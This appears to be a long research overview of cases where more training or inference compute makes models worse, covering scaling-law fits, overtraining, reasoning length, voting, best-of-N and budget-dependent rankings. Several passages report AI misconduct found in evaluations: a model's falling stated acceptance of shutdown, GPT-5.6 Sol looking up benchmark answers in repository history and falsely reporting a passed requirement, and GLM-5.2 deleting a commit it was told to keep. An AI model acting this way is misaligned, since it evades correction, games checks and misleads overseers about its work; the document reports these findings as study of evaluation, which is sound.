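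Wu and Lo's forecasting method fits one polynomial for the easiest third of the questions and another for the hardest third, using only models below the threshold. On MMLU, it predicted the rise in accuracy, while an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy did not. The forecast is less impressive than it sounds because they picked the threshold by looking at where accuracy rose and chose the shapes of the polynomials after seeing the pattern. A forecaster working before the rise could not have done either. They also caution that other tasks with sudden jumps may not split neatly into easy and hard questions.

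### Fitting curves that change direction

The usual scaling law has the form y = a + b x^(−c), where y is the error and x is the budget. With b and c positive, it can only fall. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that can also rise:

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × ... × (1 + (x/dₙ)^(1/fₙ))^(−cₙfₙ).

Each factor in parentheses adds one "break", where the curve changes slope on a graph with logarithmic axes. The constant dᵢ is the budget at which the break occurs, cᵢ is the change in slope, and fᵢ is the width of the transition. A small fᵢ gives a sharp bend. The constant a is the error that remains no matter how large the budget is.

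For example, let a = 0, b = 1 and c₀ = 0.5, with sharp breaks at 100 and 10,000. If c₁ = −0.8 and c₂ = 0.8, the error falls as x^(−0.5), then rises as x^0.3, then falls as x^(−0.5) again. It is about 0.10 at a budget of 100, 0.40 at 10,000 and 0.04 at a million. This is the shape of double descent, and Caballero and colleagues fitted the formula to real double-descent curves for translation models. With a single break, the formula can also describe a U-shape.

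Of the formulas compared, this one most accurately predicted results beyond the fitted data on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. The next best formula was the most accurate on 14% and 10%. These predictions are useful evidence because a good fit alone would prove little. A curve with two breaks has nine adjustable constants, and with enough breaks the formula can follow any smooth curve.

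But the formula can't reveal a sharp break well beyond the data, because such a break barely affects the curve before it occurs. In the example, if f₁ is 0.1, the first break raises the error by only 0.008% at a budget of 50, halfway to the break, and by 2.4% at 90. Someone with data up to 50 would need extraordinarily precise measurements to notice it. If f₁ were 1, the break would already raise the error by 38% at 50, so gradual breaks are much easier to detect early.

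Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained small models to add four-digit numbers. The break came at about 415 training examples. Although they averaged more than 1,000 runs at each size, they could predict the rest of the curve only when the fitted data extended to at least 720 examples. In a noiseless simulation, they still needed data up to about 415. Someone who had tested only the two smallest PaLM models on Hindsight Neglect would have the same problem, because the fall from 46.7% to 20% doesn't show whether or where a recovery will begin.

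Researchers can choose the number of breaks by testing the fitted curve on held-out data, but that test won't reveal a break beyond all the data either. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods, including this one, produce a single estimated curve. Forecasters who use these methods therefore have to judge separately how likely an unseen break is.

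### Overtraining and fine-tuning

Training on more data can also make a model better before fine-tuning but worse afterward. A common rule, from research on the Chinchilla models, is that about 20 training tokens per parameter make the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. Developers often go far beyond this, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving on every task as training continued to 3 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned each version to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each, and averaged three runs. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test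 of instruction following, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions, than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. Its overall performance fell to about the level of the version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

The effect depended on the fine-tuning and on the test. When the model was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept raising its scores on that skill but made it lose more of its ability on some other tasks.

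Springer and colleagues attribute the damage to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes of a given size the longer they train. They tested this on models with 15 to 90 million parameters, trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Adding the same amount of random noise to the parameters raised the loss more in models that had trained longer. At first, the benefits of training outweighed this extra damage, but eventually the damage was larger, so the loss after adding noise fell and then rose as training got longer. With more noise, the rise began earlier in training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

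They also derive the turning point for a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². It also adds parameters that noise can disturb, which costs 2dγ²σ, where d is the number of inputs and γ² is the variance of the noise. The loss after the noise therefore changes by

(2dγ² − σ)σ.

With d = 100 and γ² = 0.01, learning a feature of strength 5 lowers the loss by 15, but learning one of strength 1 raises it by 1. Training helps until the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², which is 2 here.

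A lower learning rate during fine-tuning limits the damage, but it can also stop the model from learning the new task well. When Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the new task in their small models, longer pretraining still eventually hurt performance on several datasets, though not all.

Later work suggests that the training schedule matters as well as the number of tokens. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the problem to this decay, which makes the model more sensitive to changes in its parameters. The saved versions of OLMo-1B came from one run, and the later ones had both more training tokens and lower learning rates, so the two effects are hard to separate. The small-model experiments avoid this confound because every run ended with a learning rate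 of zero, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens.

If the schedule is partly responsible, developers may be able to reduce the problem without training less. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for leaving out learning rate decay, and its experiments include billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) instead studies weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. Across nine pretrained models and six reasoning datasets, a stronger penalty led to better results after fine-tuning, and the best model before fine-tuning wasn't always the best afterward.

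Training far beyond the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter can still be worthwhile. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), the best overtrained models beat those trained at that ratio even after fine-tuning on three question-answering tasks, although fine-tuning somewhat reduced the best amount of overtraining. This is consistent with the results of Springer and colleagues, who compared two versions of OLMo-1B that were both trained on roughly 100 times the Chinchilla amount or more.

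It's unclear when larger models would be affected. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model up to 3 trillion tokens. But OLMo-1B began to decline at 2.5 trillion tokens, so if the turning point depended only on tokens per parameter, the larger model would begin to decline at about 17.5 trillion, far beyond the range they tested. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which long training reduces a model's ability to learn new things. Larger models could train on more tokens before this problem appeared, but doubling the number of parameters less than doubled the number of tokens. If overtraining follows the same pattern, the 7-billion-parameter model would start to decline before 17.5 trillion tokens.

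## When does more inference compute make answers worse?

Extra inference compute can make a model's answers worse for different reasons, depending on how it is used. A model that reasons for longer may abandon a right answer. If a model's most common answer is wrong, a majority vote over many samples will almost certainly select it. Picking the highest-scored answer from a larger set gives an imperfect scorer more chances to overrate a bad one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which accompanies a release of 1.4 million sampled answers, warns against treating such methods as interchangeable uses of a single compute budget, because they fail in different ways.

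### Longer reasoning

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* looks for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. It covers nine models from 2025: three Claude models, three OpenAI models (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3), and three that anyone can download (Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1). There were three main kinds of task:

- Counting with distractors. The prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant math or Python code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2.
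- Predicting a student's grade from habits such as study time, sleep and stress.
- Logic puzzles in which the model has to combine many clues to work out, for example, who lives where.

The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the first, they told the model how many tokens to use and added phrases such as "think harder" or, for OpenAI models, used the built-in effort settings. The table shows how performance changed as they asked for more reasoning. It omits changes that could easily be noise.

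| Task | Claude models | OpenAI models | Downloadable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, math distractors | Three worse | One better | Two better |
| Counting, code distractors | Three worse | Three better | No clear change |
| Predicting grades | Two worse | One worse | One better, one worse |
| Logic puzzles | Three better | One better | No clear change |

Claude Opus 4 got nearly every counting question right without reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% on questions with math distractors and to about 80% on those with code distractors. In its written reasoning, it often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors.

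The OpenAI models mostly ignored the distractors but had trouble with trivial questions that looked like famous puzzles. One such question gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. o3 did better on these questions when they contained more distractors, probably because the puzzle became harder to recognize. This failure depends less on the budget, since o3's accuracy stayed fairly stable when it chose its own reasoning length.

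On the grades task, study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Including 8 or 16 students with known grades in the prompt removed the decline for every model except o3-mini.

In the second setup, the researchers didn't mention length. They sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by how much reasoning the model had used. On the logic puzzles, all nine models were less accurate in their longer attempts. On counting questions with five math distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest attempts to 30% in its longest.

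These results are weaker evidence that a larger budget makes answers worse. A model that makes a mistake in a puzzle may write more and also be more likely to fail, so the extra length may be a result of the mistake rather than the cause of the failure. When the researchers asked for more reasoning on the same puzzles, the Claude models improved. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes accuracy that first rises with reasoning length and then falls as the output becomes repetitive. It also notes that shorter answers are more accurate on average, but this too may be because mistakes lead to longer answers.

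Standard benchmarks didn't show the decline. Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 stayed about as accurate on four sets of arithmetic word problems, one of which included irrelevant information. But they used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these problems, which wasn't much of a test of very long reasoning. Accuracy also stayed flat or rose with more reasoning on most of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, on which larger models had done worse. When the distractors in the counting task came from unrelated subjects such as philosophy, accuracy fell by at most about 2 points. The researchers designed their main tasks to bring out failures, so the results don't measure how often longer reasoning hurts in ordinary use.

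They also gave the models 15 multiple-choice tests of attitudes relevant to AI risk. In one test, for example, the models had to say how they felt about being unplugged because a better assistant exists. As reasoning got longer, the share of answers in which the model accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at 71–72% for DeepSeek R1.

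The researchers don't generalize from Sonnet 4's result, and I wouldn't either. They picked out this test because its trends were clear, while most of the 135 combinations of test and model showed flat or noisy trends. The answers are also only stated preferences, and Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its preference was real. But an evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 only without extended reasoning would have missed a 13-point change.

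### Does longer reasoning make errors more random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study whether a model that fails does so consistently or erratically. They divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average behavior, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts at the same question. Incoherence is variance divided by total error, which is bias² plus variance. A model can therefore become more incoherent while making fewer mistakes. For example, if bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance stays at 0.10, total error falls from 0.40 to 0.15, but incoherence rises from 25% to 67%.

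The researchers usually drew at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models. Incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning, and those questions tend to be harder. It was also higher among the longer attempts at a given question than among the shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same in both groups.

Raising the reasoning budget improved accuracy, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The paper's headline finding, that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, therefore describes natural variation in reasoning length. It doesn't imply that raising the budget will make answers more erratic.

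Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments support this only for tasks where the training goal was roughly right. The researchers acknowledge that bias could dominate if developers train a model toward the wrong goal.

### Reasoning effort in agents

Agents use tools and take many steps, so a higher effort setting changes what they do as well as how long they reason. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared a lower and a higher setting for four models on nine benchmarks, including coding, web browsing and customer service. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy.

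The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 cases include ties. Each result came from a single run of the benchmark, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), and the project has since paused testing new models to work on reliability. If effort made no difference and each comparison were a coin flip, the lower setting would win at least 21 of the 36 about 20% of the time, and counting ties would raise that probability. The result is good evidence against a large, dependable benefit in these agents, but weak evidence of harm. For the Claude models, "high" effort meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens.

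Newer models often score higher on average with more reasoning effort. In *OccuBench* (2026), a test of simulated professional tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 54.7% with no reasoning to 82.2% at its highest setting, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 70.2% at low effort to 73.8% at maximum. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), where agents build financial spreadsheets, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 86.9, 88.3 and 90.1 at low, high and maximum effort. But more effort may not improve every measure of quality. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) tested agents that build statistical models and found improvements on only some metrics. The clearest effect of effort was on resource use.

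A higher average can also hide tasks that the model no longer solves. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) tested eight recent models at several effort settings. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model Inkling solved 21 questions at medium effort that it had missed at low effort, but missed 5 that it had solved.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 76 solved tasks to 73 when it moved up to its highest setting. It gained five tasks and lost eight. With one run per setting, luck can easily explain the drop. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split of 8 to 5 or more uneven would occur 58% of the time. In a separate experiment with four runs per task, Sun and colleagues found that such losses occurred about as often as expected by chance, so they don't claim that higher effort lowers a task's probability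 of success.

Some runs show how extra work can cause a failure. GLM-5.2 passed a task about removing sensitive material from a code repository at lower effort but failed it at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run checked its work more, but it also rewrote the repository's history, which deleted a commit that the task required it to keep.

Extra effort can inflate scores too. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, the repositories' history contained the official fixes. GPT-5.6 Sol looked at the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at its highest setting. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at the highest setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of extra effort in the original version probably came from looking up the answers.

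### Majority voting

Suppose a model answers two-option questions, and that each of its answers is right with probability 0.7 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half. We ask it each question an odd number of times and take the majority answer. If the attempts are independent, the accuracy is:

| Votes | Easy questions (0.7) | Hard questions (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.550 |
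| 3 | 0.784 | 0.352 | 0.568 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.317 | 0.577 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.247 | 0.584 |
| 101 | 1.000 | 0.021 | 0.510 |

Average accuracy peaks at 11 votes and then falls toward 0.50. But on the hard questions, which make up half of the set, accuracy falls with every increase in the number of votes. So the claim that 11 votes are better than one is true only on average over the questions.

To see why the average peaks, consider what happens when we go from K votes to K + 2. The two new votes change the outcome only if the first K were split as evenly as possible and both new votes go to the side that was behind. For a question with probability p, the resulting change in accuracy is

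(2p − 1) × c × (p(1 − p))^m,

where m = (K + 1)/2 and c is the number of ways to choose m of the K votes. The easy questions gain 0.4 × c × 0.21^m, and the hard ones lose 0.2 × c × 0.24^m. The gain is initially larger, but it shrinks faster because the majority on easy questions soon becomes almost certain. The two are equal at m ≈ 5.2. Going from 9 votes to 11 (m = 5) therefore still helps, and going from 11 to 13 (m = 6) hurts.

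In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) derive a general formula for the best number of votes. For this example it gives 10.4, and the nearest odd number is 11. They call a question easy if voting would get it right with enough votes, and hard if it wouldn't. With more than two options, a question can be easy even if the model is usually wrong. For example, if the right answer comes up 40% of the time and three wrong answers come up 20% each, the right answer wins in the long run.

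Average accuracy can also fall before it rises. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, it starts at 0.45, falls to 0.416 at 11 votes and then rises toward 0.50. Someone who tried only a few votes would conclude that voting lowers accuracy.

Chen and colleagues tested voting with GPT-3.5 on four sets of multiple-choice questions, averaging over 1,000 runs. On high school physics questions, accuracy rose and then fell as votes were added. When the model first filtered out answers it judged wrong, accuracy fell and then rose. In both cases, more votes improved accuracy on easy questions and reduced it on hard ones. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the best number of votes for a current model could be very different, but adding enough votes lowers any model's accuracy on questions where its most common answer is wrong.

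Whether voting helps depends on the kind of error. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's probabilities on GPQA over up to 32 attempts and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while bias didn't change. Averaging reduces erratic mistakes but not consistent ones, and a majority vote makes a consistent mistake more likely to be the final answer.

On the hard questions in the example, at least one of 11 attempts is right 99.6% of the time, but the majority is right only 25% of the time, so majority voting usually discards a right answer that the model produced.

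### Choosing the best of many answers

Another way to select an answer is to use a scorer, often called a reward model, which estimates how good each answer is. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are good and get a score of 0.8. Another 89.9% are bad and get 0.2. The remaining 0.1% are also bad, but the scorer mistakenly gives them 1.0. Best-of-N returns a good answer if the sample contains at least one good answer and none of the overrated ones, which has probability

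0.999^N − 0.899^N.

In this example, the chance that the chosen answer is correct is 10% with one sampled answer, 65% with 10, and peaks at 95% with 44. It then falls to 90% with 100 and 37% with 1,000, because a large sample is likely to contain a wrong answer that the scorer overrates. The average score of the chosen answer keeps rising, so someone who tracks only the scores will see steady improvement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem, called overoptimization, in 2023.

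Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on how far best-of-N can fall short of a better way of answering. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, and with quality measured from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at most

C/N + ε√N.

C measures how rarely the model produces good answers. If the better way always gives a good answer and 10% of the model's own answers are good, C is 10. The scorer's mean squared error on the model's ordinary answers is ε². The first term falls as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises because best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely, including those the scorer gets badly wrong. The mean squared error on the chosen answers can therefore be up to N times ε², and taking the square root gives ε√N.

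With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is smallest at about N = 159, where it is 0.19. By N = 10,000 it is back to 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. A rising upper bound doesn't prove that performance falls, but Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the shortfall does grow roughly like ε√N. In practice, people may not know where the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt.

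Their corrected method, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much it can favor any answer. It works as follows:

1. The model writes N answers, and the scorer rates them.
2. Each answer gets a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. The user chooses β, and the method sets λ so that the average weight is 1.
3. The method goes through a set of sampled answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one it accepts.

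In the example with the overrated answers, β = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 0.307. Good answers have a weight of 9.9 and overrated ones a weight of 13.9. For large N, the method returns a good answer 98.6% of the time and an overrated one 1.4%. Generating more answers doesn't change these figures, because the method can never make overrated answers more than 13.9 times as likely as they were originally. Best-of-N would return an overrated answer 63% of the time at N = 1,000.

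The method still depends on a good choice of β. With β = 0.0001, λ is 0.9, so only overrated answers have a positive weight and the method eventually returns only those. The ideal β depends on the scorer's error and on how rarely the model produces good answers, both usually unknown. Even for a given β, performance can fall somewhat as N grows, but once N is large enough it can't fall below a fixed floor.

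Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K math problems with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and four scorers. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer, using 8,192 answers for best-of-N and the best β for the corrected method.

| Size of scorer (parameters) | Best-of-N | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
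| 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Best-of-N did worse than a single answer only with the smallest scorer. With the two largest, the methods were about equally good. The correction is therefore most useful when the scorer is poor. Choosing the best β also favored the corrected method, since a user without known answers couldn't tune β that way.

### When extra compute does help

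According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), extra compute works best when it produces varied, relevant attempts and there is a reliable way to evaluate or combine them. With a perfect check, more attempts can't reduce the chance of getting a right answer, because one correct attempt is enough. In the voting example, 11 attempts with a perfect check would average 99.8% accuracy, compared with 58.4% for the majority vote.

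Harder tasks need more reliable checks. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the model keeps trying until an answer is accepted. If the model is right 40% of the time, 98.5% of accepted answers are right. If it is right once in 1,000 attempts, 9.1% are. More attempts raise the chance that the check accepts an answer, but they don't improve these percentages.

An agent's own checks may not be enough to catch its errors. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, agents that took explicit steps to verify their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. But this may be partly because agents find it easier to verify their work on tasks they would have solved anyway. Sun and colleagues found that on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked their work more at higher effort, whether they passed a task at both effort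 settings or failed it at both. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at its highest setting that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the benchmark's test.

When an external check is available, Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if the answer fails. This matched or beat always using the highest effort for every model and benchmark they tested. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, although four of the eight models cost more to run this way. Part of the improvement comes from getting a second attempt after a reliable check of the first. A fairer comparison would also give the high-effort model a second try after a failed check.

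Retrying and averaging also work only if failed attempts can be discarded. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is often impractical for agents acting in the real world. If an agent has already sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file, retrying or averaging can't undo that action.

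## Can the better of two systems change with the budget?

Yes, the better of two systems can change with the budget. Two methods that use the same number of tokens can change rank as that number changes, and an AI agent can make more progress than a human expert at some budgets but less at others. Newer models usually beat older ones at large budgets, but the order is less stable at small budgets. Some rankings hold at every budget tested, such as a larger model beating a smaller one from the same family.

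### A common test for six models

McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations each of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and GPT-5 (5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. They ran all six models on five benchmarks with the same agent software. They also reused data from two AISI hacking evaluations, run under similar rules on a partly different set of models, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

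On the five main benchmarks, each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarized the earlier part and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers, but a run ended early if a separate model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent. In one condition, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, its score). In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved.

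The table shows the models' average gain from the largest budget in common use to the largest tested. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many fields, and FrontierMath has very hard math problems.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
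| Terminal-Bench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The size of the gain depends on the starting budget. In its July 2026 summary of this work, AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%. The table shows gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points for them because it starts from the largest published budgets.

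Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where being able to resubmit added 25.2 points when the models learned whether they were right and 9.3 when they didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically clear effect on eventual success.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

A token budget can be used for one long attempt or split equally among ten independent short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two, counting a task as solved if any attempt solved it. On all five benchmarks, the long attempt did better at small budgets, but at the largest budget the ten short attempts did better on average over the models.

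| Benchmark | Total budget where ten attempts overtake one | One attempt, largest budget | Ten attempts, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | about 23,000 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 219,000 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | 5–10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 9–10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23–30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |

The crossover happens at a larger budget when a task takes more work. Suppose a model solves a programming task half the time if it has at least 2 million tokens, and never with fewer. With a total of 10 million tokens, one long attempt succeeds 50% of the time, and ten attempts of 1 million each always fail. With 20 million, each of the ten attempts has just enough tokens, and at least one succeeds 99.9% of the time. A HealthBench answer takes far less work, so ten attempts of about 2,300 tokens each were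 enough to overtake a single attempt.

On FrontierMath at 10 million tokens, ten short attempts beat one long one by 2.8 points on average over the six models. But GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, three of the four newest models in the study, all did worse with ten attempts. Opus 4.6 also did worse with ten attempts on Terminal-Bench. The evidence from FrontierMath is thin, because with 12 tasks and six models, a gain of 2.8 points amounts to two of the 72 combinations of model and task.

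The HealthBench result has a different weakness. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, graded the answers. McFadyen and colleagues checked it on answers where two stronger graders roughly agreed, and found that its score was more than 0.20 too high on 17% of them and more than 0.20 too low on 18%. A conversation counts as solved if any attempt scores above 0.38, so one overgenerous grade among ten attempts can make it count as solved. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, but that would be right for an average of scores, not for this measure. Grading errors may therefore explain part of the gain and make the crossover look earlier than it is. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, because the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a similar check.

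All these crossovers also assume a reliable way to pick out the successful attempt.

### Newer and older models

At the largest budgets, newer models usually scored higher. McFadyen and colleagues report rank correlations between score and release date for the six models, which imply how often the newer model in a pair was ahead. It was ahead in 14 of the 15 pairs on both Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, 13 on Humanity's Last Exam, and 10 on SWE-Bench Pro, where one other pair tied. On HealthBench it was ahead in only 8, so release date was almost no help in predicting which model was better.

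The order was less reliable at small budgets. The researchers also recorded the budget at which each model first solved more than 5% of a benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, the older model reached that point first in 4 of the 15 pairs but was still ahead at the largest budget in only one, so the two curves must have crossed in at least three pairs. The same reasoning gives at least four crossings on FrontierMath and two on Humanity's Last Exam. Some of these crossings could be noise, because 5% of a benchmark is very little, especially on FrontierMath, which has only 12 tasks.

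McFadyen and colleagues looked at individual tasks to find out why newer models do better with large budgets. They called a task unlocked if a model solved it in at least two runs. Newer models unlocked more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and solved their unlocked tasks more consistently on five, but they used clearly fewer tokens per solved task on only four. If newer models only used tokens more efficiently, an older model could catch up by using more of them, but it can't catch up on tasks that it fails at every practical budget.

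A budget that is too small can also make different models look the same. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed a test at 10 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that with up to 100 million tokens, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

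Newer systems have since completed a harder network with stronger defenses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that the two models in its title succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. This ranks the three models under the conditions AISI tested, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed with a much larger budget.

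AISI reported in July 2026 that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, and described the detailed analysis as forthcoming. The range alone doesn't separate real losses from luck. Suppose a newer model solves a task 80% of the time and its predecessor 60%. With five runs of each, the newer model will solve it less often than the older one 14% of the time by chance. If both have a 50% success rate, this happens 38% of the time. Some of the reported losses are therefore probably luck, but newer models may also have become worse at some tasks.

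### The speed of progress at two budgets

A larger budget can change the gap between two models even when it doesn't change which one is better, so it can also change how fast AI seems to improve. AISI measures improvement with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. At 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's hacking exercises.

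AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, found the first sign that the budget mattered when they tested models on cyber tasks with up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models released in November 2025 gained more from the larger budgets than earlier models did. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

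The tests also showed that the budget with the highest success rate doesn't have the lowest cost per success. As the budget grew, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes first fell and then rose. Very short attempts rarely succeeded, and very long ones often kept using tokens after they had gone wrong. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60.

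In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models, measured with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI kept the cap low because, without it, the newest models solved almost every task in the suite, so AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. The longest task in the suite took a human 12 hours.

By July, AISI had also estimated horizons at 50 million tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled four times at the smaller budget, a 16-fold increase, it would double 6.4 times at the larger budget over the same period, an 84-fold increase. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

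The likely reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found this pattern across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, even when it looked only at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that separate a very good model from a fairly good one. For frontier models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

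The exact figures are uncertain, partly because the choice of models affects the estimated speed about as much as the budget does. At 2.5 million tokens, the doubling time was 4.7 months (about 143 days) for models since late 2024, but only 67 to 91 days for models from the past year.

Second, 14 hours is longer than any task in the suite AISI had described earlier, and only six tasks in that suite took eight hours or more. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, the estimate extends the fitted curve beyond the data. AISI also used a fitting method that penalizes extreme values. This produces a finite horizon even for a model that solves nearly everything, but the result then depends partly on the strength of the penalty. Horizons are growing quickly at both budgets, but their doubling time depends on the budget.

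### Humans and AI agents

RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks from 2024, provided an early and well-known example. AI agents scored higher than human experts at small budgets and lower at large ones. METR, the nonprofit that built the benchmark, calls this a "tortoise-hare" pattern and believes it still fits most tasks.

With larger budgets, models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept improving for longer than METR's researchers had expected. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a post by METR researchers, joelbkr recalls that scores kept rising as the researchers took the best of more and more attempts, although a single attempt tended to level off. Taking the best of many was realistic because agents could usually see their scores on these tasks as they worked.

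The crossover may still exist, because humans can stay ahead at large budgets if their scores rise faster than the agents' do. But the post also argues that agents would look even stronger if the comparison used total cost instead of time or number of attempts.

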